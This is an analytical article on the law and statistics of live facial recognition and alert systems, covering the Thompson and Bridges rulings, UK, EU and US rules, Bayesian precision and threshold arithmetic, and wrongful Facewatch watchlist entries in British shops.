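Near London Bridge in February 2024, facial recognition software mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers were therefore questioning the alleged victim of the man they were looking for. Holgate and Farbey recorded that the officers doubted they had the right man, and that they threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give fingerprints. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, the officers also inspected him for scars and tattoos.

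Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted within its legal powers. The force paid Thompson a settlement and the claimants dropped the part of the case about his stop, so the High Court never ruled on whether the officers should have held him. The rest of the case challenged the policy that the force adopted in September 2024, seven months after the stop.

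The claimants accepted that police may use live facial recognition in principle, but argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which means the rules must be public and clear enough that decisions don't depend on an officer's whim. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights had found that a British anti-terrorism power failed this test because it let officers stop and search people on a hunch.

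The dispute centred on crime hotspots. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across, and a hexagon can count as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the speed at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local policing area. Police can also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The claimants' expert, Martin Utley of University College London, estimated that together these rules would allow cameras in 85% of London's area, and later calculated 62%.

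The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It found that the policy limits why police may use the cameras, whom they may look for and where, and that these limits work together. A senior officer must also refuse any deployment that would be disproportionate. The claimants had objected that the policy lets police identify hotspots partly from "operational experience", but the judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge of London rather than one officer's instinct.

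The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They said he had examined only one of several constraints, and that the share of London the cameras could cover did not show that the choice of any site was arbitrary. Their reasoning is logical, but it also shows how little the claimants had asked the court to decide, since a policy can be clear and still permit cameras in most of a city.

### Why Bridges won and Thompson lost

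Six years earlier, a Cardiff man named Ed Bridges had won a similar case against South Wales Police. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force's documents had no criteria for where it could use the cameras. The documents allowed the watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased.

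Bridges lost his argument that the use of the cameras was disproportionate. The court held that the effect on a passer-by whose data the system deletes at once is negligible, and it would not multiply that effect by the number of people scanned. But Bridges was not on the watchlist and nobody stopped him, so this reasoning does not help a force justify what happened to Thompson.

The main difference between the two cases was the written policy. To avoid the South Wales result, a force has to set out its criteria for choosing people and places before it switches the cameras on. It should also delete unmatched faces automatically, a step the Court of Appeal called "crucial". The law firm CMS, in *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), expects the reasoning to carry over to privacy claims against private companies, so a shop would be wise to write down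 its criteria too.

### What the court did not decide

The claimants did not argue that the cameras were disproportionate or challenge the National Physical Laboratory's accuracy tests. They also did not develop a case on race, and the judges said the risk of discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". The judges declined to consider permanent cameras such as those in Croydon, calling this speculation.

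The judges noticed that some watchlists, which held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names, were exactly the same size at different locations. They accepted that the force may have used the same list twice. But this concerned how police apply the policy, which the claim did not cover.

In *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues treat these gaps as questions for others to take up. One is who will check that officers have reasonable suspicion when a match contributes to a stop or arrest. A court can review a policy, but it sees an individual stop only if the person sues. They also question whether the cameras are worth the effort, since the equality regulator found that positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the watchlist, or about six people for a list of 10,000. That low yield suggests that most people on the list have little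 connection to the place where the cameras are used, though it doesn't prove the cameras are a waste, because the six might include a rapist.

The legal blog Inforrm reported in May 2026 that Thompson intended to appeal and that Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal. No decision on permission to appeal appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the ruling stands for now.

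### Britain's planned law

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would replace the current mix of rules on facial recognition with a specific law. Police would have to show that their use of it is proportionate and led by intelligence, so that they use it only where they believe wanted people could be present. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee the police and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

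The framework would also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Businesses, including shops, would get a separate legal code. This partly answers Page's complaint in *Two cameras, two rules* (2026) that police and private cameras in the same street are subject to different rules, and that a reform covering only the police would do little to improve public understanding.

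In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the official who monitors police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan but asked for missing details: how the government would define necessity and proportionality, whether the watchdog would have enough money, and how anyone would enforce the rules against businesses. Enforcement matters most for someone like Ruth, because an unenforced code would not get her back into the shop. Webster expects the details in a Police Reform Bill. The announcement proposes no change to the grounds for holding or arresting someone, so an officer with an alert would still need reasonable suspicion to do either.

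### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is much stricter about live use by police. It bans them from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes:

- finding missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery

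Even then, the country must have passed a law that allows it, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases, when police must request approval within 24 hours. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. London's hotspot deployments would be hard to fit into these exceptions, since ordinary theft is not on the list of crimes.

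The ban covers law enforcement, so it does not stop a supermarket from scanning its customers, though data protection law may. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a system that scanned everyone who entered its shops, looking for people whom courts had banned.

The Act also requires at least two people with suitable training and authority to separately confirm an identification before an operator, public or private, acts on it. They can work for different organisations, so a shop with one cashier at night could use an analyst at the supplier as the second person. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border officers if they consider the rule disproportionate. Operators must also monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

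These duties are not yet in force, although the ban on live police use has applied since February 2025. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. For stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments did not change the wording of the two-person rule.

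The amendments also clarify that if a supplier lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A shop that buys a camera system in 2028 may therefore get one that was not built to the new standard. The shop can avoid this by making compliance a condition of the contract.

### American states and cities

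In the United States, most limits on facial recognition come from states and cities. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that requires police to get a warrant for live identification, except in emergencies and some searches for missing people. Under the same law, a match alone cannot establish probable cause. Maryland's law, which took effect in 2024, has the same probable cause rule, bars police from using live identification, and limits other searches to a list of serious crimes.

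Some places restrict how businesses use face recognition. Portland, Oregon, has banned them from using it in places open to the public since 2021, which would rule out a system like the one in Ruth's supermarket. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect face measurements, and people can sue if they don't. A shop would struggle to get that consent from everyone who walks past its camera. New York City requires only a sign at the entrance, but New York State banned face recognition in schools in 2023. At the federal level, the FTC has barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security.

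Legislatures revise these laws often, so an operator should read the current text for each site. The laws are mainly about faces. Metal scanners and gun detectors don't identify anyone, so the ordinary rules on stops and searches are the main limit on what their alerts can trigger.

### Evidence for each restriction

The table lists what police or staff need in addition to the alert. The law requires very little for the first two rows, so those entries describe sensible practice.

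| Restriction | Police | Shop or venue staff |
|---|---|---|
| Watched | A human check that the alert is plausible | The same |
| Approached | A comparison of the pictures with the person, who can usually walk away | The same |
| Refused entry or told to leave | A legal power, such as a court order banning the person from the place | Confirmation that this is the listed person and that the entry is correct; the reason must not be discriminatory |
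| Held | For a search in England, facts suggesting that the person has a weapon or stolen goods now; for a brief stop in the US, specific facts linking them to a crime | In the US, good reason to believe that they have stolen goods, such as seeing them hide an item; in England, the grounds for a citizen's arrest |
| Arrested, or subjected to force | Confirmed identity and a current warrant, or independent evidence of an offence; without a warrant in England, also a reason why arrest is necessary; no more force than is reasonable | In England, a theft in progress or one that really happened, an urgent need to act and no officer able to do it; in the US, whatever state law requires; no more force than is reasonable |

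## Setting the alert threshold when real threats are rare

Whether a guard or an officer has good grounds for acting on an alert depends partly on how likely the alert is to be right. A supplier can't give one figure for every site, because that likelihood depends on how common real threats are among the people who pass the camera. The operator has to work it out for each site and decide how high it must be to justify acting.

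### From counts to a formula

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera in a week and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The detector picks out 80% of listed people and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others. It raises 40 correct alerts and about ten false ones, so its precision is 80%. If the operator moves the camera to a street where only five listed people pass, it raises four correct alerts and still about ten false ones. Precision falls to 29%, although the software and its settings are the same.

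To write this as a formula, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of listed people who trigger an alert) and *e* the false-positive rate (the share of everyone else who does). Correct alerts make up *bd* of the crowd and false ones (1 − *b*)*e*, so:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)e)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. It is often easier to use with odds:

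odds that an alert is right = b/(1 − b) × d/e

In the example, *d*/*e* is 0.8 divided by 0.0001, so an alert multiplies the odds that the person is a threat by 8,000. On the busy street, the odds start at about 1 to 2,000 and end at 4 to 1 in favour. On the quiet street, they start at about 1 to 20,000, so the person is probably innocent even after an alert.

Critics of police cameras often use this arithmetic. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *WA police facial recognition* uses an example with 100,000 innocent people, one suspect and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That gives 100 false alarms, so an alert has a 99% chance of being for an innocent person. The calculation is correct, but the assumed error rate is about 150 times the rate police in Western Australia later reported from their trial. At the reported rate, the same crowd would produce less than one false alert on average.

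### The same error rate with opposite results

From September 2024 to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces. The cameras raised 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted ten as false, and officers made 962 arrests. In February 2026 the British Transport Police began a trial at London railway stations, using NEC software that the National Physical Laboratory had already tested for the Metropolitan Police. By June the trial had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

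The Metropolitan Police and the railway police had almost the same false-positive rate, about one in 315,000 faces on London's streets and one in 330,000 at the stations. But 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false, compared with 100% of the railway police's.

Nearly everyone in both crowds was not on the list, so any alert they triggered was false. The Metropolitan Police got one correct alert, meaning an alert for someone on the list, for roughly every 1,500 faces. At that rate, the station cameras would have raised more than 200 correct alerts by June, so chance can't explain why they raised none.

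Either very few listed people walked through the stations or the cameras missed them. If each listed person had an 80% chance of triggering an alert, the cameras would miss all three of any three who came less than 1% of the time, which suggests that hardly any came. But cameras don't always work as well on site as in a test. During the laboratory's trial in Cardiff, the cameras failed in the heat, and the replacement recognised far fewer people until the testers changed its settings. A seeded test at the stations would show which explanation is right.

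Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the trial, quotes Fraser Sampson, a former British biometrics commissioner, as saying that the place, the time of day, the watchlist and the likelihood that particular people will be there all have to fit together. He added that deterring shoplifters in a supermarket is very different from catching people on public transport. This is probably because shoplifters often return to the same shop, while wanted people have no particular reason to pass through a station such as Euston.

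Other police trials fit the same pattern. The cameras in Croydon raised just one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reported that Essex Police also had one false alert. The Australian figures come from the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* and cover a five-month trial that ended in October 2026.

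| Operation | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 315,000 | 0.5% |
| Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | at least 174 | 1 | 470,000 | 0.6% or less |
| Essex Police | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 383,000 | 1.6% |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 153,000 | 3.1% |
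| British Transport Police, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 500,000 | 100% |

The Croydon row assumes that each of the 173 arrests followed a separate alert. The railway force has the lowest false-positive rate in the table but also the lowest precision.

The base rate can also vary within one force's area. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australian cameras raised one alert for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 elsewhere. If false alerts were as common at the show as in the rest of the trial, one or two of its 15 alerts were probably wrong.

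People have argued for years over whether to measure false alerts as a share of all faces scanned or as a share of matches. According to DIGIT, when the Metropolitan Police first put the cameras into regular use, the force said that they wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 faces scanned. An independent report that the force had commissioned found the technology "81% inaccurate" because it counted only the matches.

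The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) also suggests a ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned for most uses. At exactly that rate, the Metropolitan Police would have had about 3,100 false alerts last year against 2,067 correct ones. That ceiling may be tolerable for a small deployment with plenty of officers, but it's far too loose for a force that scans millions of people.

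### How much a handful of errors can prove

A rate based on one event is very uncertain. The single false alert among 500,000 railway passengers gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 90,000 to one in 20 million. The Metropolitan Police's ten errors give a much narrower range, from about one in 170,000 to one in 660,000. The two forces' rates could therefore be identical or differ several times over.

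The railway's 100% is even less reliable because it rests on one alert. The absence of correct alerts is better evidence. When something hasn't happened in *n* attempts, a rough upper limit for its rate is 3/*n*, so the true rate at the stations could be as high as one correct alert per 167,000 faces. Combined with the Metropolitan Police's false-positive rate, that would mean a precision of about 65%. The system might therefore be right more often than not, and the trial might have produced no correct alerts by chance. But the result does rule out a precision close to the 99.5% that the Metropolitan Police achieved.

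The same limit applies to trials that report no errors. Immigration officials tested live facial recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025, with a threshold of 0.64 and lists of up to 4,868 people. The system scanned about 7,500 faces and produced no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The true false-alert rate could still have been one in 2,500, more than 100 times the Metropolitan Police's. The Irish Times' *Facial recognition trial on Dublin-Holyhead route scans thousands but finds no matches* (2026) reported that by the following April the trials had covered over 10,000 faces and produced two alerts in all. Two alerts are too few to estimate precision reliably.

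The police force that runs the cameras usually also decides which alerts were false. Officers can be fairly sure if they stop the person and check a document, but if the person disappears into the crowd, they have only two pictures to compare. Big Brother Watch observed earlier London deployments and saw people trigger alerts without being stopped. It says that police sometimes recorded these matches as true without further verification.

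If 50 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,067 "true" alerts were really lookalikes who walked on, it would have had six times as many false alerts, although precision would still be 97%. In Western Australia, the arrests, sex offenders, welfare checks and wrong alerts add up to 287, so the published breakdown doesn't account for at least five of the 292 alerts. An auditor should ask how many alerts were confirmed, how many were disproved and how many were never resolved.

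### What moving the threshold does

The best public evidence on thresholds is *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the full account of the laboratory's test of the NEC software. Volunteers walked past police cameras about 4,000 times among ordinary shoppers. The testers later ran the recorded video against a list of 178,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' pictures on it, and scaled the false-positive rates down to those expected for a list of 10,000.

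The table applies those rates to an imaginary crowd of 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on the list. That proportion is close to the rate of correct alerts in Western Australia.

| Threshold | Detection rate | Listed people found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 18.8 | 65 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 17.6 | 27 | 39% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 17.0 | 14 | 55% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 16.4 | under 4 | at least 80% |
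| 0.64 | 79% | 15.8 | under 4 | at least 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.62 misses two or three more listed people but prevents false alerts on more than 60 innocent people. The better-known detection rate of 89% at 0.60 comes from settings that accept lower-quality face images, which also slightly increased false alerts. An operator comparing two products needs to know their image-quality settings as well as their thresholds.

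The overall precision at a threshold can mislead, because alerts that score just above the threshold are right much less often than the average alert. At a threshold of 0.56, 22% of alerts are right. But the alerts that score between 0.56 and 0.58 flag about one listed person and 38 innocent ones, so only 3% of them are right. An operator deciding whether to lower the threshold should look at the alerts this would add.

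The Metropolitan Police's false-positive rate on the street is far lower than most of these figures. That is consistent with the test, which had no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 but was too small to measure a rate below about one in 25,000. The threshold that produced the force's results is less clear. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, gives it as 0.6, while the force says it typically uses 0.64.

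### How errors grow with the watchlist

Let *f* be the chance that the software wrongly matches one passer-by with one listed face. The chance that it gets that comparison right is 1 − *f*. With *N* faces on the list, the chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − f)^N

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) provides a realistic value of *f* for software that Essex Police used, made by the Israeli company Corsight. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, and with 18,000 faces on the list, it reports one false alert per 5,700 people. That is about one error per 100 million comparisons. With 10,000 faces on the list, the formula then gives about one false alert per 10,000 people.

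While the result stays small, it is almost exactly *N* times *f*, so doubling the list doubles the false alerts. By this arithmetic, doubling the crowd has the same effect, although the College of Policing's guidance says that list size affects the number of false alerts less than crowd size does. For very large lists the growth slows, because nobody can be falsely flagged more than once per pass. Software comparing a live camera feed with the 16.5 million facial records in Britain's Police National Database would flag about 15% of innocent passers-by.

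The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but comparisons of real faces are not. In the Corsight test, all seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people. The average number of errors still grows with the list, but the errors repeatedly affect the same people. Ruth may pass a thousand cameras without triggering an alert, then trigger one every time she goes to buy milk.

An operator can offset the extra false positives from a longer list by raising the threshold. With Corsight's software, an increase of 3.5 points roughly halves the false-positive rate, so it would cancel out a doubling of the list. Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 reduced detection from 89.3% to 86.7%, a modest reduction that applies to every listed person, including the most dangerous.

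### A school with 200 cameras

Gun detection has no watchlist, so its false alarms grow with the number of cameras and days instead. Suppose a school has 200 cameras and each produces one false alarm per 1,000 days. A 180-day school year has 36,000 camera-days, which means 36 false alarms, or about one a week.

Real guns are much rarer. If one appears in front of this school's cameras every 50 years (an illustrative guess), staff will deal with 1,800 false alarms for each real one, even if the detector never misses a gun. The chance that a given alarm is real is then 0.06%. A setting with a tenth as many false alarms would raise that chance to about 0.6%, but the detector might miss the real gun.

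### When an alert is worth acting on

How to respond to an alert with, say, a 5% chance of being right depends on what happens to the person if it's wrong and what the restriction achieves if it's right.

Let *p* be the probability that the person really is a threat, *H* the harm of restricting an innocent person and *B* the benefit of restricting a real threat. On average, acting gains *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

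p > H / (H + B)

Suppose a quick bag search at a stadium gate does 1 unit of harm to an innocent fan and 49 units of good if the bag contains a weapon. The search is justified if the chance of a weapon is above 1/50, or 2%. Holding someone for half an hour might do 10 units of harm if they are innocent and 40 of good if they are armed, which puts the threshold at 10/50, or 20%. An alert that means a 5% chance of a weapon justifies the search but not the holding. Each restriction therefore needs its own threshold, because a single threshold for every response would be wrong for most of them.

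A response should be judged by the harm and good it adds compared with the next mildest response. Suppose a short conversation does 1 unit of harm if the person is not a threat and 40 units of good if they are, while holding the person does 10 of harm or 50 of good. Compared with doing nothing, holding is worthwhile when the chance of a real threat is above 17%. Compared with the conversation, it adds 9 units of harm and only 10 of good, so it is worthwhile only above 47%.

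The probability has to be that the person is a threat, not just that the match is correct. The Metropolitan Police's 99.5% is a reasonable starting point for deciding whether to speak to someone, but an arrest also depends on whether the person is wanted at all, which that figure doesn't measure. The legal tests for stops and arrests also apply whatever the result of the calculation, so an operator can use the rule to decide against a lawful restriction but never to justify an unlawful one.

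### Disagreements about the costs

The people who judge how much harm and benefit to count rarely bear the harm. Under the College of Policing's guidance, the senior officer responsible for the system decides how many false alerts are acceptable. Police tend to see the harm as small. Western Australia's police commissioner, Col Blanch, said of the nine false alerts there, "No one was arrested. No one made a complaint", according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody minded. Blanch added that each alert had led to an interaction with the person. Most such interactions are probably brief, but Shaun Thompson's lasted half an hour.

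The benefit is as disputed as the cost. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that the Metropolitan Police can't prove the cameras do more for public safety than other methods unless it publishes their full cost. Garbett, a London Assembly member, wants the force to stop using the cameras, but her point doesn't depend on opposing them. The officers beside a camera van could be doing other work, so *B* should include only what the cameras add.

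Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to keep a retrospective search system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A detective who values every lead and has time to check them may sincerely accept more false matches in exchange for more leads, but the innocent people among those leads would probably give *H* a higher value.

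People who disagree about the harm of a restriction can still agree on whether to act on an alert. Suppose a head teacher puts the harm at 1 and a parent puts it at 10, and both put the benefit at 49. The head teacher should then act on alerts that are at least 2% likely to be right, and the parent on those at least 17% likely. Both should act on an alert that is 99% likely to be right, and neither should act on the school's alarms, which are only 0.06% likely to be right. They need to settle their disagreement only for alerts between 2% and 17%.

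The threshold is harder to set when the benefit is very large. If stopping a school shooting is worth 10,000 times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.01% and the school should respond in full to all 36 alarms a year. One reason to do so is that nobody wants to be the person who ignored the real one. But *B* is the value of stopping a shooting multiplied by the chance that the response stops it, and a few seconds' extra warning may not raise that chance much. *H* is also large if the response is armed police running towards a teenager. And by the thirtieth false alarm, staff may respond so slowly that most of the benefit is lost.

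The rule also leaves out the harm of scanning everyone, which critics consider central. Civil Liberties Australia objected that police scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever", Bot Mutiny reported. This harm occurs whether or not an alert follows, so it belongs in the decision to switch the cameras on. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3,300 faces per arrest and Western Australia about 11,300. The railway trial's 18 deployments cost about 64 pence per face and led to no arrests. British Transport Police has since taken the cameras to Underground stations and extended the trial to November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). More scanning will give a more precise estimate of the error rate, but it won't find many people unless those on the watchlist are likely to use the stations.

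### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule requires a probability, but a detector usually gives only a score. A face match score of 0.64 doesn't mean a 64% chance that the match is right. In the NEC test, pictures of two identical twins matched with scores of 0.7 to 0.8, which are typical for two pictures of the same person. If only one twin were on a watchlist, the other would also trigger an alert.

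Scores are calibrated when they match what happens. For example, nine in ten alerts marked 90% should turn out to be right. An operator can calibrate scores by recording each alert and its outcome, grouping the alerts into bands by score, and counting how many in each band were correct. This takes many alerts. Early in the Western Australian trial, two of 33 alerts were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. By the end, nine of 292 were wrong. The share fell from 6% to 3%, but with only two early errors the drop could easily be chance, and dividing 33 alerts into bands would have left very few in each.

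Calibration doesn't carry over well from one site to another either. Suppose alerts in one score band are right 90% of the time in a town centre (odds of 9 to 1). At a station where listed people are 100 times rarer, the odds fall to about 0.09 to 1, so an alert with the same score has only about an 8% chance of being right. The operator has to recalculate for each site, and again whenever the list changes substantially.

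### A band for a closer look

Operators can set two alert thresholds instead of one, because reviewing an image unnecessarily does little harm. If a score is above the higher threshold, staff may approach the person after the usual human check. If it falls between the two, someone examines the image more closely, and staff do not approach or follow the person or lock anything unless that examination reveals something new.

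With the NEC figures, thresholds of 0.56 and 0.62 would put about two people on the list and just over 60 people not on it in the middle band for every 100,000 passers-by. At half a minute each, checking them would take about half an hour. That could be time well spent if the list contains people wanted for murder, but not if it is mostly shoplifters. Mansfield also found that false alerts at the lowest thresholds fell disproportionately on Black people, which is another reason why alerts in this band should not trigger a stop.

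Reviewing an alarm helps because it changes the probability that the gun is real. Suppose a reviewer at the 200-camera school recognises 95% of real guns and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. Confirmation then multiplies the odds of a real gun by 47.5, raising the probability from 0.06% to about 2.6%. That exceeds a 2% threshold for a mild response, such as quietly keeping other pupils out of the corridor, but is far below a 20% threshold. A second camera angle, or a call to a teacher in the room, could raise or lower the probability much further.

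The reviewer has to check the alert quickly, because a person on a pavement may be out of sight within a minute. If the reviewer still can't tell by then whether there is a threat, the probability of one is about the same as before the check, and staff should let the person go.

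## Deciding who goes on a watchlist

This arithmetic assumes that the people on the watchlist belong there. If they don't, a correct face match can still get an innocent person thrown out of a shop. How often that happens depends on who may add an entry, what evidence they need, how good the picture is, which sites receive the entry and when someone deletes it.

### How Facewatch lists someone

A member of the shop's staff reports the woman who stole the spirits, the one Ruth looks like, to Facewatch. The report includes a picture and a witness statement, which should show that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect her. Facewatch says it reviews every report for both. Staff don't need to have spotted the theft at the time, because Facewatch keeps the face of everyone who enters the shop for up to seven days. A guard who notices on Friday that bottles are missing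 can go back through Tuesday's customers.

No police officer or court has to agree before someone is added to Facewatch's watchlist. Big Brother Watch objects that the list has no criminal threshold. Facewatch does remove an incident after a finding of no crime, an acquittal or the end of proceedings, but this only helps people whose cases get that far. However, a list limited to convicted people would leave out most shoplifters, because most shop thefts in Britain never lead to a conviction. A shop also has good reason to want to recognise a man who threatened a cashier last week.

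Some reports may not concern crimes. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2022 complaint to the regulator that cited report categories such as "urban explorer" and "other".

Other shops then receive alerts about the woman. Biometric Update reported that in 2022 these shops could be up to eight miles away in London and up to 46 miles away in rural areas. A 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, so one report from a village shop could trigger alerts about her in several counties. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said in SecurityBrief UK that more than half of all alerts result from incidents in other stores. A guard who gets one of these alerts sees the type of offence and can check whether the face matches. He can't check whether the accusation is true, because only the shop that uploaded the incident report can view it.

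The entry lasts up to 12 months from the woman's last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an assault causing injury or a threat of either. According to SmarterArticles, nobody tells her about it, so she will probably find out when a guard walks up to her.

### Customers who had paid

Byron Long bought cat treats at B&M's Cardiff Bay shop on 9 April 2025. When he came back on 29 April, a member of staff told him in front of other customers that he was a thief and was barred. The shop accused him of stealing £75 worth of goods on his earlier visit, but staff couldn't tell him which ones, according to the BBC's *Man 'branded a thief' after shop's facial recognition error*. CCTV footage showed him paying. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused.

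Long was lucky that the footage still existed. He said he had been told it was three days from deletion. His entry could have stayed active until the following April, well after the best proof of his innocence had been deleted.

Facewatch told the BBC that its system "worked exactly as it should", which is true of the matching. *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology* (Shipton, 2025) reports that when Long complained, the company told him that authorised users submit the incident data and must confirm that it is accurate. It had suspended the user responsible. Big Brother Watch argued that this explanation contradicted Facewatch's promise to review every incident. Both statements could be true if the reviewer reads the witness statement without watching the footage, but such a review would approve any false accusation with a properly written statement.

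Danielle Horan had a similar experience at Home Bargains. On 24 May 2025 the manager of a branch in Salford told her to leave and, when she protested, advised her to contact Facewatch. On 4 June she took her 81-year-old mother to another branch, in Manchester, where staff surrounded her at the door. She learned after repeated emails that someone had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls on 8 May. Her bank records and a review of the incident showed that she had paid.

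Facewatch told Horan that it "relies on information submitted by stores" and had suspended the branches involved, according to the BBC's *Woman mistaken for thief after shop face scan alert*. Home Bargains declined to comment but later apologised to her, Saatchi and Quinn reported.

Some wrong entries may be deliberate. A former security guard at a shop that used Facewatch said that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). This is one person's account, but such abuse is clearly possible when one employee's report can bar someone from dozens of shops. Big Brother Watch also said that 21 people wrongly flagged by shops had contacted it over the past year. We can't calculate an error rate from that number, because nobody knows how many others were wrongly flagged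 but never complained.

### What 99.98% leaves out

Facewatch's 99.98% covers only the matching of faces. To find out how often an alert is about someone who really did something, an operator also needs to know how many entries are valid:

share of alerts that are right = share of correct matches × share of valid entries

Suppose 1% of entries are invalid, and the people concerned trigger alerts as often as everyone else on the list. Then about 99% of alerts (0.9998 × 0.99) would be right. Facewatch sent 516,739 alerts in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. About 100 of them would have been false matches, and about 5,200 would have been correct matches with people who shouldn't have been on the list. The 1% is only an illustration, since Facewatch has not published a figure. But unless the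 true share of invalid entries is tiny, improving the entries would protect far more people than improving the software.

Wrong entries on a watchlist may soon do more harm. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) reported that the supermarket planned to add up to 150 stores to the 55 that already used Facewatch. Biometric Update reported that Facewatch also plans to alert the police automatically when the most serious offenders on its list enter a shop. A false accusation can already lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch's *AI facial recognition wrongly flags a software engineer and midwife as criminals* (2026) reported that police arrested Rennea Nelson, a midwife who was six months pregnant, after a B&M shop in Essex falsely accused her of shoplifting.

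### What the British regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had examined Facewatch before any of these cases. In a letter closing its investigation, the ICO (2023) said it had told the company that it was breaching eight provisions, including those on fairness and transparency, how long to keep data, handling criminal allegations and the rights of children. The ICO agreed that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose, but found that Facewatch had failed to balance that purpose against people's rights.

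The ICO took no action against Facewatch because the company had made or promised changes. The ICO withheld most details of those changes from the public version of its letter, so outsiders can't tell whether they should have prevented Long's listing. Biometric Update's *Facewatch facial recognition declared compliant with UK data protection law* presented the outcome as a finding of full compliance. The ICO was more cautious in the letter, warning that further incidents could lead it to reopen the matter. In February 2026 the ICO confirmed to Long that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch, according to Shipton's (2026) *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*.

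### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, according to the FTC, which later barred it from doing so. Rite Aid trained store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and its watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid generally kept their pictures indefinitely and told staff not to reveal the system to customers.

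The company's rules for pictures required an evenly lit face with both ears equally visible, no glasses and a neutral expression. But staff often uploaded blurry stills from security cameras, pictures from their phones and even photographs of a video screen. One employee told the supplier that most of the images were inadequate, partly because many crimes happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

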